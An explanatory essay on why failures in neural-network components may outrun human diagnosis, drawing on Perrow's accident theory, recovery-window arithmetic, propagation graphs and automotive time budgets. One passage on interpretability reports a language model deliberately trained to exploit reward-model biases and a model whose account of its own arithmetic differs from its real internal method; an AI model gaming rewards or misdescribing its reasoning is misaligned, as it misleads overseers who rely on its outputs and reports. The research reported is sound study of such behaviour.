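# Diagnosis time and failure propagation time in systems with neural-network components

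## The argument and the ideas behind it

Diagnosis time is how long people need to find out why a system has failed. Failure propagation time is how long the failure takes to spread from one part of the system to another. The comparison has drawn new interest as firms and public bodies build neural networks into larger systems. A neural network's behaviour comes from training on data, so when it goes wrong, nobody can simply look up the reason. According to one argument, which starts from the sociology of industrial accidents, such a failure will do lasting harm before anyone understands it, even in systems that leave people hours or days to act.

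Suppose a grocery wholesaler uses a neural network to predict how much of each product its shops will sell in the coming week, and an ordinary program turns the predictions into orders. One Monday the predictions for chilled food go wrong. The staff notice at once, because the order list shows 4,000 crates of yoghurt instead of the usual 400, and hardly any milk. They find nothing wrong with the sales figures that went into the network, and the ordering program has applied its rules correctly to the predictions. The fault must be in the network, but they can't trace it any further because no line in the network mentions yoghurt. On Thursday the dairies load their lorries, and from then on the wholesaler owns the yoghurt, most of which will spoil.

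The network is a learned component, which means its behaviour comes from data and not from written rules. The wrong predictions are the failure, and the defect that causes them is the fault. The recovery window is the time from the first wrong prediction on Monday to the loading on Thursday, when the loss becomes one that nobody can undo. Diagnosis has two parts, localising the fault and explaining it. The staff have localised the fault to the network, but they cannot explain it because they do not know what in the network produces the figure of 4,000 crates.

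### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers, such as last week's sales, the price and the date, into a prediction. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds up the results. For example, a unit with weights of 0.8 and −0.3 turns the inputs 10 and 4 into 6.8. The unit then applies a fixed rule, such as replacing any negative total with zero, and passes the result to the next layer, which does the same with other weights. The last layer produces the prediction. The fixed rule makes the network harder to interpret, because a unit at zero contributes nothing to the next layer, so the same weight can matter a great deal for one set of inputs and not at all for another.

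The weights usually start as random numbers, and a training program adjusts them without anyone choosing their values. The program runs the network on past cases with known answers, measures the error in each prediction, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this many thousands or millions of times, until the predictions are good enough to use. Engineers wrote the training program and picked the data, so they know how the weights came about, but they don't know what any particular weight is for.

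The ordering program, by contrast, contains lines that somebody wrote, such as "if stock falls below 200 crates, order 500", and somebody else can find, read and change them. The network contains no such lines. Whatever makes its predictions rise before a public holiday is typically spread over a great many weights, which also contribute to predictions that have nothing to do with holidays. The wholesaler could print out every weight, but this would not help. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, give the size of GPT-3, an early large language model, as 175 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Reading them at one number a second would take a person about 5,500 years and would not reveal a rule. A forecasting network is far smaller, but it presents the same kind of difficulty.

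Bianchi and colleagues also describe how intermediate checks are lost when one network replaces a chain of separate steps. Early machine translation first labelled the parts of speech, then transferred the words, then built the inflected forms. Developers put checks on each step that could catch an error before the next step used it. A single network now does the whole job without those checks.

### Complexity and coupling

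The accident theory predates these systems. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it in *Normal Accidents* (1984; second edition 1999), based on the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that two properties of some systems lead to accidents that careful people cannot prevent.

He called the first "interactive complexity", meaning the degree to which parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. One of his examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The wreck happened to gash the ship where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked along a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. No designer had meant to connect the tank with the engine room. The crew, who perhaps did not realise that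 oil was burning, sprayed water on the fire and spread it.

Perrow writes that interactions like this are often "incomprehensible for some critical period of time", because people frequently cannot see what is happening and may not believe it when they do. *Book Review*, an Ohio University course text on the 1984 edition, explains this disbelief. An operator with ambiguous readings forms a tentative picture of the situation and acts on it. If the first results fit, the operator forgets that the picture was tentative and is puzzled by later readings that contradict it, instead of using them as clues.

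The second property, coupling, describes how much slack a process has. According to Perrow, a tightly coupled process cannot wait until someone attends to it. Its steps run in a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the result, and there are barely enough supplies and people. Designers must build in any buffers beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, staff can improvise a substitute or stop for a while. Tight coupling therefore takes away the time people would use to work out what has gone wrong, and Perrow warns that until they know, their interventions may make things worse.

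Three Mile Island had both properties. According to the chronology in *Book Review*, four failures coincided in the first thirteen seconds, including a relief valve that stuck open and its indicator light, which showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators took eight minutes to discover that closed valves were blocking the emergency water supply. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out a third of the coolant. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* adds that operators would have easily handled any of the four failures on its own. Over half the core melted, and the accident would have been worse without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours after it began.

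Perrow charted systems by complexity and coupling, with nuclear plants in the corner where both are high. Operators there depend on indirect instruments, and the fuel gives off heat for days after the chain reaction stops, so they can't pause the plant to think. Universities are complex too, because complexity in Perrow's sense requires only that parts affect one another unexpectedly, not that the technology is advanced. But loose coupling makes universities safe. Perrow points out that they can find a substitute for an absent teacher, retract or delay a mistaken decision, and let students take courses in another order. A dam is tightly coupled but has simple interactions, so engineers can understand why it is failing but may still be unable to stop it.

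Perrow insists that both properties come in degrees, but his chart has no scale in minutes or hours. *Book Review* comes closest to giving one when it says that a system is not tightly coupled if everything in it happens slowly "on the scale of human thinking times". That makes coupling relative, and the argument about neural networks depends on this. If people need longer to think, a slower system can leave them as little chance to recover as a fast one did before. Here, coupling is tight if the recovery window is seconds or less, moderate if it is minutes to days, and loose if it is weeks or more. The wholesaler, with its three days, is moderately coupled, and a fault that its staff could understand in an afternoon would not endanger it.

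The argument takes from Perrow the idea of a race to understand a failure before it spreads, but it does not need his claim that some accidents are inevitable. A normal accident, in his strict sense, requires two or more failures that interact even though everyone is trying hard to be safe. One faulty network in an otherwise healthy supply chain would be, in his terms, a component failure. He applied the label "normal accident" sparingly. Bianchi and colleagues present the Chernobyl disaster as having unfolded much as he outlined, but Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, denies that it was a normal accident and blames management.

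That claim is the contested part. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call it too pessimistic. They object that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundant equipment, which does add complexity. Engineers can also simplify a design or loosen its coupling, and a ship can carry lifeboats without a complete list of the ways it might sink. Yet their account of a system accident still compares diagnosis time with propagation time, since events escalate before operators can understand the situation and take the right corrective action. Most of the support for the theory consists of case histories, though Perrow's article does cite one study, by Wolf and Berniker (1999), that found a way to apply both properties to chemical plants empirically and, in his judgement, bore the theory out.

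### How writers on AI took up the theory

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, applies both properties to AI. He treats complexity largely as opacity. When an AI system errs, staff may be unable to tell whether the cause was a faulty sensor, biased training data, an input designed to mislead the system, or a virus. They may also learn little from near misses, because it can be unclear what a near miss would look like. Coupling comes from speed and networks. When AI systems trade against one another or operate on a battlefield, errors are "hard to halt in time", and a human supervisor with the power to intervene may be too slow to do so.

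Maas makes an exception for decisions with a looser link to irreversible physical outcomes. Biased risk scores in criminal sentencing do harm, but human organisations act on them at their own pace, which in principle gives staff some time to spot errors. The wholesaler falls between military systems and criminal sentencing, and Maas does not settle such intermediate cases. His argument rests on analogy with nuclear forces, aircraft and air defence. An error rate he quotes, 15 to 50 per 1,000 lines of code, comes from earlier estimates for the software industry and does not measure errors in neural-network weights. He describes his recommendations as largely speculative.

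Bianchi and colleagues put AI on Perrow's chart, with one point for current AI and another for future models. They regard current AI as highly complex. They are less consistent about coupling. They write that current models are not tightly coupled, since few systems feed one model's output into another, but they go on to describe language applications built as chains of models that pass errors from one to the next. They see a high potential for tighter coupling, as when a language model has access to a car's brakes and steering. They suggest that a screen asking the driver to confirm each operation would keep the coupling low. They placed both points by judgement rather than measurement, and their description of current AI, written in 2022, is now dated.

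Four years later, in *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) surveyed 226 records on frontier AI in critical infrastructure such as energy, water and healthcare. They come closest to the argument about time when they warn that failures may spread through AI software at automation speed, "reducing time for investigation and intervention". Their synthesis is qualitative. They counted publications but did not time any failures, and they call the empirical evidence on such spread sparse. Neither Maas nor Bianchi and colleagues measured anything.

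### The argument in three premises

These writers supply the pieces of an argument that none of them sets out in this form:

1. Learned components take a long time to diagnose.
2. In moderately coupled systems, failures cause irreversible loss in less time than that.
3. Nobody can correct a failure before diagnosing it.

Moderately coupled systems that rely on learned components therefore lose their recovery window. The wholesaler still has three days, but they pass before anyone can use them to recover.

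The first two premises establish only that diagnosis takes longer than the failure takes to spread. They imply that the wholesaler will still have no diagnosis on Thursday, but not whether the yoghurt is on its way. The third premise adds that people cannot correct a failure until they understand it, so a late diagnosis means a late correction. This is a stronger claim than any in Perrow, who held only that people who act without understanding may make matters worse, not that they cannot succeed.

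The conclusion depends on every premise. If the staff could find the reason by noon on Tuesday, they would repair the network with more than a day to spare, even if the lorries still left on Thursday and nobody could correct anything without a diagnosis. If the bad orders were for tinned soup, which the supplier takes back for two months, a three-week investigation would be only a nuisance. If a manager could switch the network off on Monday afternoon and repeat last week's order, no crates would go to waste, however long the diagnosis took.

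The second premise depends on whether diagnosis takes longer than the window of the system in question, not on whether it is long by some general standard. The argument therefore concerns moderate coupling in particular. If loss follows within seconds, people cannot respond in time however well they understand the fault, so an unreadable network makes the situation no worse. If loss takes months, even a slow investigation may finish in time.

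The argument also requires "diagnosis" to mean the same thing in the first and third premises. The wholesaler's staff localised the fault on Monday but could not explain it. If explaining a fault in a learned component is slow but localising it is not, and correction requires only localisation, then each premise is true under a different meaning of "diagnosis" and the conclusion does not follow.

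## The recovery window: comparing the speed of a failure with the speed of the response

Localising a fault and explaining it both take time, and spacecraft engineers count the two separately. Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, in *Fault Management Metrics*, propose a way to measure how well a spacecraft copes with failures, and they draw on their work on the Space Launch System, a large NASA rocket. They treat fault management as a control loop on top of the ordinary controls, which acts when those no longer work. The loop has five steps. In the case of a satellite that turns too slowly, they would run as follows:

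1. Detection. A monitor shows that the rotation rate is below its limit.
2. Localisation, which they call fault isolation. Engineers or on-board software find the part responsible, perhaps a thruster valve or a blocked propellant line.
3. Explanation, which they call fault identification. Someone finds out what is wrong with that part. A valve may stay shut because it has jammed, lost power or received a stray command.
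4. Decision. Someone, or a program, chooses what to do, such as switching to the spare thrusters.
5. Corrective action. The spare thrusters take over.

Their third step is a little narrower than explanation in the sense used here, because it means picking the right failure mode from a list that engineers draw up beforehand. The list for the Space Launch System had over 16,000 failure modes, but a trained network comes without such a list.

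Johnson and colleagues describe what follows a failure as a "race condition". The effects need time to travel from the cause to the point where they defeat the system's goal, and a response generally works if it finishes before they get there. The time that counts is the time for the whole loop, so a fast corrective action is no help if the diagnosis before it was slow. As an inequality:

detection + localisation + explanation + decision + corrective action < recovery window

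The left side is the response time, R, and the right side is the recovery window, W, so the condition is R < W. If a response skips a step, the time for that step is zero. Perrow's concept of coupling concerns only W, since tighter coupling means a shorter window.

The same response to the same failure can succeed or fail depending on W alone. Johnson and colleagues consider a hypothetical planetary probe whose computer stops, so a timer has to restart it. With the figures they assume, a restart works 95% of the time while the probe is cruising and 92% while it is gathering data. It never works during the manoeuvre that puts the probe into orbit, because the probe loses control before the computer is running again. For that phase, they let several responses run at once because running them in turn would take too long, even though the responses may interfere with one another dangerously.

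Each step of the response must be correct as well as fast. For the computer failure during the cruise, the probe's monitors can in principle detect 99% of cases, they do detect 99.9% of those, and the restart works in 95% of detected cases, so the response succeeds 94% of the time overall. A wrong localisation leads to the wrong action while the failure keeps spreading. More time makes this error less likely. If three parts are equally suspect, the first guess is right one time in three, but a crew with time to try all three will find the faulty one. Swapping parts in turn also combines localisation with repair, because the swap that works shows where the fault was.

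The slowest step in recovery is the one worth improving, and it need not be diagnosis. Kim and Shin (2000), in *Evaluation of Fault Tolerance Latency from Real-Time Application's Perspectives*, apply the same inequality to the computers that control aircraft and industrial processes. Their version is slightly stricter, because the computer must recover early enough to finish calculating its next command before the deadline. In their example, whose parameters they admit are somewhat arbitrary, diagnosis takes 50 milliseconds and bringing a switched-off spare module into service takes 500. None of the four recovery methods they compare is acceptable with a deadline of 500 milliseconds, even with more accurate diagnosis and faster detection. Keeping the spares switched on cuts the time to bring one into service to 100 milliseconds. Two of the methods, both of which start by repeating the failed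 instruction without a diagnosis, then work for deadlines above 200 milliseconds.

### How soon the loss can come

Engineers can quantify the recovery window with a timed failure propagation graph. Abdelwahed and Karsai (2009), in *Failure Prognosis Using Timed Failure Propagation Graphs*, define it as a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node represents either a root cause or a resulting departure from normal operation. Each arrow is labeled with the shortest and longest times the failure can take to travel along it. An OR node fails once the failure arrives along any incoming arrow, while an AND node fails only after it has arrived along all of them. The time to criticality is the shortest time the failure can take to get from the present state to a critical one. When measured from the onset of the failure to an irreversible loss, it is the shortest recovery window the graph allows.

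Suppose A is a failed component, B is a part that depends on it, and C is the loss. The failure takes 1 to 3 hours to spread from A to B, 2 to 6 hours from B to C, and 5 to 8 hours from A directly to C. C is an OR node, so either route is enough to cause the loss.

- The earliest arrival through B is after 1 + 2 = 3 hours, and the earliest direct arrival is after 5. The loss can therefore come after 3 hours.
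- The route through B can take as long as 3 + 6 = 9 hours, but by then the failure has already arrived directly, which takes 8 hours at most. The loss therefore comes after 8 hours at the latest.

The second result follows from a rule that *Automated Verification and Tightening of Failure Propagation Models* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2016) states formally: at an OR node, the failure cannot take longer than the maximum delay of any active incoming arrow. Designers of the response have to assume 3 hours, because nobody can tell beforehand which route the failure will take or how fast it will spread. A response that took 5.5 hours, the midpoint, would be too late whenever the failure spread quickly. But Johnson and colleagues point out that an overly pessimistic forecast has much the same effect as a false alarm, because people replace a part or stop a system before they need to.

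Changing the design changes the recovery window. If C were an AND node, such as a device that stops only when both of its sensors have stopped, the failure would have to arrive by both routes. The loss would then come after 5 hours at the earliest and 9 at the latest, which gives people two more hours they can rely on. Arrows can also depend on the system's operating mode. If staff switch within the first 3 hours to a mode that breaks the link from B to C, the failure can reach C only by the direct route, so they have until hour 5, whether or not they know what is wrong with A.

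A change of mode can also shorten the window. Bittner and colleagues use the example of two sensors, each with its own battery and a generator to charge it. When a generator fails, its battery keeps the sensor running for a while. If one battery fails, the system can switch to powering both sensors from the other, but that battery then runs down sooner if its own generator stops.

The recovery window ends at the loss, which may occur some way downstream of the first visible effect. Jeremy Johnson's master's thesis, *Fault propagation timing analysis to aid in the selection of sensors* (2008), shows this for the RS-68 rocket engine. A fuel valve that sticks shut may do no serious harm at the valve itself, but oxygen continues to enter the combustion chamber behind it without fuel, and the mixture may explode. Johnson adds up the delays along each path and compares when the failure reaches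 a sensor with when it reaches the critical point, because a sensor that the failure reaches only after the explosion can't give a warning.

His typical delays vary widely with what carries the failure. Electrical effects take 1 to 10 milliseconds, those carried by a flowing liquid 5 to 30 milliseconds, computations 10 to 100 milliseconds, and radiated heat minutes to hours. Johnson and colleagues give hours, days or weeks for failures of a spacecraft's thermal protection, which is slow enough for ground staff to follow the trend and plan a response. In an ordering system, much of the delay comes from a timetable, because a wrong order can pass through the software in seconds and then wait days for a lorry to leave.

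A graph is reliable only if its arrows and delays are correct. According to Bittner and colleagues, engineers often draw these graphs by hand, and it is difficult to ensure that nothing is missing and that the delays are right. They propose model checking, in which a program examines all the behaviours that a formal model of the system allows and reports any that the graph does not cover. They tested it on industrial examples from work with the European Space Agency and Boeing. A missing arrow is dangerous because it can make the window look longer than it is. Someone who overlooked B in the example above would plan for 5 hours and might suffer the loss after 3. Perrow's interactive complexity amounts to arrows that nobody has drawn. An engineer would probably not have thought to draw one from the oil tank of the *Dauntless Colocotronis* to the ship's engine room.

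Leaving delays out of a model can also hide failures. *A Model-Checking Approach to Analyse Temporal Failure Propagation with AltaRica* (Albore, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2017) models the computer that works out an aircraft's airspeed from two pressure readings. A missing airspeed is less dangerous than a wrong one, because the pilot can see that it is missing and use another instrument. Adding delays to a model without any revealed failure modes that the original could not show. Delays in a network or a computation can make a monitor miss a failure altogether, as well as detect it late.

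### A worked case

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose the wholesaler also uses its network to order fresh fish, and the supplier loads its lorries 24 hours after the first wrong prediction. Once the lorries leave, the wholesaler has to pay for fish it cannot sell. The staff take 3 hours to notice the strange orders, 2 hours to trace them to the network, 1 hour to decide what to do, and half an hour to roll back to last month's version. They finish 6.5 hours after the first wrong prediction, 17.5 hours before the supplier loads the lorries.

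Now suppose that the firm forbids a rollback until someone has explained the failure. If an ordinary program had made the predictions, a programmer might need 8 hours to find the faulty lines. The response would take 14.5 hours and still be in time. Explaining the network's failure takes 10 days, which brings the total to 246.5 hours, so the lorries leave more than nine days before the staff are allowed to act.

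Fast diagnosis does not help if the failure is noticed too late. If the orders look plausible and detection takes 30 hours instead of 3, the fish is already on its way when the staff begin to respond. The totals become 33.5, 41.5 and 273.5 hours, and all three responses come too late, including the one that requires no explanation.

### When both times vary

In practice neither time is fixed, and Johnson and colleagues treat both as probabilities. The simplest way to do this is to assume that the two times are independent and that each follows an exponential distribution. That means the event is equally likely to happen in any short interval, however long people have already waited. Let L be the average time until the loss and R the average response time. In a short interval of length dt, the chance of the loss is dt/L and the chance that the response finishes is dt/R. Whichever comes first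 decides the race, so the chance that the response wins is its share of the two:

(1/R) ÷ (1/R + 1/L) = L/(L + R)

If L and R are equal, the chance of acting in time is one half. The third column below shows the results for the fish orders when the loss occurs after 24 hours on average. In the last column, the lorries run on schedule, so only the response time varies and the chance is 1 − e^(−24/R).

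| Response | Average response time | Chance of acting in time, both times vary | Chance of acting in time, loss at exactly 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback without explanation | 6.5 hours | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Rollback after explaining a readable program | 14.5 hours | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Rollback after explaining a network | 246.5 hours | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The exponential assumption is crude. It gives a 4% chance that the lorries leave within the first hour, which would not happen under any timetable, and so the third column understates the chances for the two quick responses. The assumption makes almost no difference for the network, because its average response time is about ten times the window. When the times vary, slow detection no longer rules out a response within the window. If the average detection time rises to 30 hours, the chances in the third column fall to 0.42, 0.37 and 0.08.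 Opacity still does harm, but less than before, because slow detection removes much of the readable program's advantage.

The more doubtful assumption is that the speed of a failure and the speed of the response are independent. Kim and Shin also assume that the steps of a response take independent lengths of time, although they concede that the steps depend on one another. A fast failure may get a faster or a slower response. An order for 4,000 crates does damage quickly but is easy to spot, whereas an error of 3% in every order may go unnoticed for weeks and cost little per order. If fast failures are also the more conspicuous ones, people will act in time more often than the formula predicts. But a failure that spreads fast may also set off alarms in every department at once, which makes it harder to localise. People will then act in time less often than predicted.

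### Where opacity decides the outcome

The worked case shows when it matters that nobody can read a network. Detection, localisation, decision and rollback together take 6.5 hours for either kind of component. Only the explanation differs, at 8 hours for the program and 240 for the network. If the firm insists on an explanation, opacity changes the outcome only when

6.5 + 8 < W < 6.5 + 240

that is, when the window is between 14.5 and 246.5 hours. Outside these limits, the outcome is the same for either kind of component. Between them, the firm would have saved its stock with a readable program and loses it with a network. More generally, opacity decides the outcome only if the window is longer than the response time with a readable component and shorter than the response time with an opaque one.

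If the response does not wait for an explanation, the 8 and the 240 drop out of the calculation, and both limits become 6.5 hours. The network may be as hard to interpret as before, but that no longer affects whether the fish is lost.

This result assumes that opacity slows only the explanation. If opacity also slowed localisation, it would still decide the outcome for a narrower range of windows, even with an immediate rollback. For example, if staff needed 12 hours instead of 2 to establish that the fault was in the network and not the sales data, they would be ready after 16.5 hours instead of 6.5, and opacity would decide the outcome for windows between those two lengths.

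Better monitoring lowers both limits of the band by the same amount. When detection takes 30 hours, the limits are 41.5 and 273.5 hours, and the 24-hour window for the fish orders is shorter than both. The firm loses the fish with either kind of component, so the network's opacity is not the reason for the loss. If better monitoring cuts detection to 3 hours, the limits drop to 14.5 and 246.5 hours. The window now falls between them, and opacity becomes the reason for the loss. An investigator who looks only at the network would describe both cases in the same way.

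The argument is too broad because it covers moderately coupled systems in general. Moderate coupling includes windows from minutes to days, and with these figures only windows longer than 14.5 hours fall inside the band. A system with a 2-hour window is also moderately coupled, but a readable program would not save it if staff had to explain the failure before responding. The position of the band depends on how long explanations actually take, which has to be measured.

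If the times vary, the band has no sharp boundaries. Under the exponential assumption, the readable program's advantage over the network in the chance of acting in time is largest when the window averages about 60 hours, the square root of 14.5 × 246.5. The chance is then 0.80 for the program and 0.20 for the network. With an average window of one hour, the chances are 0.06 and less than 0.01, so both responses are very likely to be too late. With six weeks, they are 0.99 and 0.80. The wholesaler's yoghurt has a window of three days, which is close to the point where being able to read the component helps most.

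### Time budgets in industry

Car makers already compare the two times. Their standard for electrical and electronic safety, ISO 26262, defines a fault tolerant time interval. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, give its definition as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. It is a minimum for the same reason that the designer in the example above had to assume 3 hours. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that this interval must be longer than the sum of a detection interval and a reaction interval, which ends when the system has reached a safe state. This is the condition R < W, but R includes no time for finding the cause, because engineers can do that after the car has reached a safe state.

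The standard measures time from the fault, whereas the recovery window starts at the failure. For a broken wire the difference may be negligible. But a flaw in a network's weights can lie dormant for months until an unusual input triggers it, and until then a monitor of the outputs has nothing to detect. For learned components, it is usually more useful to measure from the failure.

*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) gives time limits for an automated driving system that BMW was testing on the road. The system has two channels, each with its own sensors, computers, brakes and steering, and each able to drive the car. If one fails, the control logic must switch to a working fallback within 200 milliseconds, and the car must begin to slow down within 200 milliseconds of the switch. The logic can switch without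 identifying the cause of the failure, and it also switches if the channel simply stops sending signals. Schmid and colleagues assume that the fallback works the same way after any failure, which requires that no single cause can disable both channels.

Four other safety goals for the same car have an interval of zero, including the goal that the system must not leave its path and cause a collision. No response can satisfy R < W if W is zero, so faster diagnosis would not help. Engineers have to prevent such failures or build the system so that they have no effect.

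A successful switch to a fallback channel can introduce a second time limit. The channel is meant for temporary use, so the car asks the driver to take over and carries out an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking, if nobody does so in time. The guidelines to the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), therefore treat the fault tolerant time interval together with one for emergency operation. The wholesaler would face a similar limit after its rollback, because last month's network will become less accurate as the season changes. The rollback would give staff more time to explain the failure, but only until the older network became too inaccurate to use.

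Such budgets are less exact than figures in milliseconds suggest. In *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), Jones and colleagues report that the standard requires engineers to determine the interval and divide it up, but offers very little guidance on how. Engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. The paper proposes replacing that judgement with a score from 0 to 100, based on distance, relative speed, road conditions and similar factors. The interval would end when the score passes a set threshold. The start of a hazardous event is unlikely to be easier to identify in a supply chain, where a loss may build up over many orders.

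Engineers can also try to shorten the response by moving the computing into one central unit. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* notes that a function spread over many components reacts more slowly, because each component adds a delay. A central unit removes some of these delays, but its failure affects everything unless the designers include a duplicate.

These car systems respond automatically. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) applies the same intervals to networks of connected devices, where people are also involved. If the system tolerates the fault, an automatic reaction has to succeed before the interval ends. Otherwise, staff work through a cycle in which they observe, orient themselves, decide and act. Their response then includes finding out what is going on, which uses up some of the window.

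The process industry has a similar budget, called the process safety time. Nuclear engineers have explicitly included human diagnosis in the calculation. In 1983, Swain and Guttmann published a curve relating the chance that operators fail to diagnose an event to the time available to them. Drawing such a curve for learned components would first require knowing how long people take to diagnose failures in them.

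## Why a neural network takes long to diagnose

An engineer diagnosing a failure in an ordinary program often starts with a message that names a line of code. Suppose the wholesaler's ordering program crashes because a supplier has entered a pack size of zero. The program prints an error trace, a list of the lines it was executing, ending with a division by the pack size. The engineer reruns the order in a debugger, which pauses the program after each line and displays every variable, and sees the zero reach the division. The record of changes shows that a colleague deleted the check for zero in March. The engineer now knows where the fault is and how it causes the failure.

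A program can also give a wrong result without crashing. This leaves no error trace, but the record of changes still helps. If the program was right a month ago and colleagues have made 1,000 changes since, the engineer tests the version halfway through to find out which half of the changes introduced the fault. Each test halves the number of changes left to search, so ten tests are enough (2^10 = 1,024). The search ends at a single change, often a few lines long, and its author can usually say what it was for.

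An engineer learns much less by applying the same steps to the network. Its prediction of 4,000 crates produces no error trace, because 4,000 is as valid a number as 400 and every multiplication worked. The engineer can step through the calculation and see that unit 212 in the third layer went from 0.7 last week to 2.9 this week, but the unit has no name, and nobody knows what its value should be. Searching the history works better at first. If the training program saved a copy of the weights every night, a few tests may show that the trouble began between Tuesday's copy and Wednesday's. But training may have shifted every weight slightly that night in response to 100,000 sales records, so the staff know which version to avoid without knowing what is wrong with it.

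### What makes the explanation slow

Much of the difficulty arises because a network's behaviours share the same weights and units. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, explain this partly by noting that a model represents more concepts than it has units, so it cannot give each concept its own unit.

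A toy network with three units, A, B and C, shows why this matters for diagnosis. On a public holiday, A and B are 1 and C is 0. In hot weather, A and C are 1 and B is 0. During a promotion, B and C are 1 and A is 0. The next layer can still tell the three situations apart. To recognise a holiday, it calculates A + B − C, which is 2 on a holiday and 0 in the other two situations. Similarly, it uses A + C − B to recognise hot weather and B + C − A to recognise a promotion.

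Suppose the network orders too much before holidays, and an engineer switches off unit A because it is active on every holiday. The holiday signal falls from 2 to 1, but so does the hot-weather signal. The promotion signal, B + C − A, rises from 0 to 1 on holidays and hot days, so each registers as half a promotion. Unit A was involved in the original failure, but switching it off has created two new ones.

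Real networks also tend to reach one answer by several routes at once. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model, adds 36 and 59. One route estimates the sum, while another computes its last digit. Asking the model how it got the answer does not reveal these routes, because its explanation is the method taught in school, carrying the 1.

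When several routes inside a network contribute to an answer, an explanation that covers only one of them can look complete. Lindsey and colleagues examined a language model that had been deliberately trained to satisfy the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One absurd bias favored chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The internal route that represented the reward models' biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Stronger routes ran from features active in any recipe, with or without chocolate. Yet suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". An engineer who stopped after this successful intervention would have missed most of the mechanism.

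The parts of a network also have no specification. A function in the ordering program has a stated purpose, such as converting a number of pots into full packs, rounded up. If it converts 25 pots into 2 packs of 12 instead of 3, the fault is in that function. The staff can say that the whole network should predict sales accurately, but not what any layer should pass to the next, so they have nothing to compare a layer's output with.

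The defect may lie outside the weights. The 4,000 crates could come from a corrupt sales record in the training data, a training objective that penalised empty shelves far more than waste, a date in the wrong format, or a failing processor. In a language model, the cause could also be the wording of the prompt or the random choice of words. Several causes can also combine. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures. The habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions. A prompt that asked for playful language explained part of it. A reward signal meant to encourage that personality also favoured answers with creature words. This did not explain why goblins also appeared without the personality, but the evidence suggested that later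 training had spread the habit, partly because the company reused the models' own answers as training examples. OpenAI contrasts this with ordinary model bugs, which show up as a sudden shift in a test score or a training measure and point back to a specific change.

Finally, the same input may not produce the same failure twice. A language model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones. Even without random choices, results can vary slightly, because computers round after each addition and may add numbers in a different order on different runs. A computer that keeps four digits gets 1000 when it calculates 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, but 1001 when it adds the two small numbers first.

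Variation between runs makes the search through old versions much longer. Suppose a faulty version fails in only 1% of runs. The chance that it completes k runs without failing is 0.99^k, which drops below 5% only after 299 runs. Testing ten versions then takes up to 2,990 runs. If all ten are faulty, the chance of recognising every one is still only about 0.95^10, or 0.60, and a single mistake sends the search in the wrong direction. Computers can do these runs in parallel, so the search mostly takes machine time. But if the only known failure took an automated assistant an hour to reach, each run takes a lot of that time.

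### When a fault is diagnosable

Control engineers have a precise definition of when diagnosis is possible at all. Sampath and colleagues introduced it in 1995, and Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis (2018), in *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems*, recount how it came about. The theory treats a system as a source of sequences of events. Sensors record some of the events and miss others, and the fault is one of those they miss. A fault is diagnosable if the recorded events always establish with certainty that it has occurred, within a bounded number of events afterwards. Formally, a fault f is diagnosable if there is a number n for which the following holds:

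If a sequence s ends in f and is followed by a continuation t of at least n events, then every sequence the system could have produced with the same recorded events as s followed by t also contains f.

The original example was a building's heating system, with one sensor for water flow and another for pressure at the pump. Suppose the controller has opened the valve and started the pump, but no water flows. The valve has stuck shut if there is pressure at the pump, and the pump has failed if there is none. With only the flow sensor, the two faults could leave the same record, and nobody could tell which had occurred. In general, a fault is undiagnosable if the system can produce two sequences with identical records, one with the fault and one without it, and can continue both indefinitely.

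The wholesaler's network could have such a fault. Suppose it starts to predict sales of 300 crates of a yoghurt when customers want 400. The shops receive 300 crates and sell them all, so the prediction looks perfect every week, as it would if demand had fallen. This fault is undiagnosable from the sales figures alone, but it may become diagnosable if the shops also record when a shelf is empty.

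A bounded delay is not enough if the bound is longer than the recovery window. *Safe diagnosability of discrete event systems* (Paoli and Lafortune, 2003) therefore also requires detection before the system executes a forbidden sequence of events. Paoli and Lafortune developed the property further in *Safe diagnosability for fault-tolerant supervision of discrete-event systems* (2005), which concerns controllers that must handle faults while the system runs. Suppose the network predicts demand for 600 crates when customers want 400. A week later, 200 unsold crates make the error obvious, so the fault is diagnosable. But it is not safely diagnosable, because the forbidden event is loading the lorries on Thursday, before the sales figures are available. In practice, staff would have to set the detection deadline somewhat before loading to leave time to decide and act.

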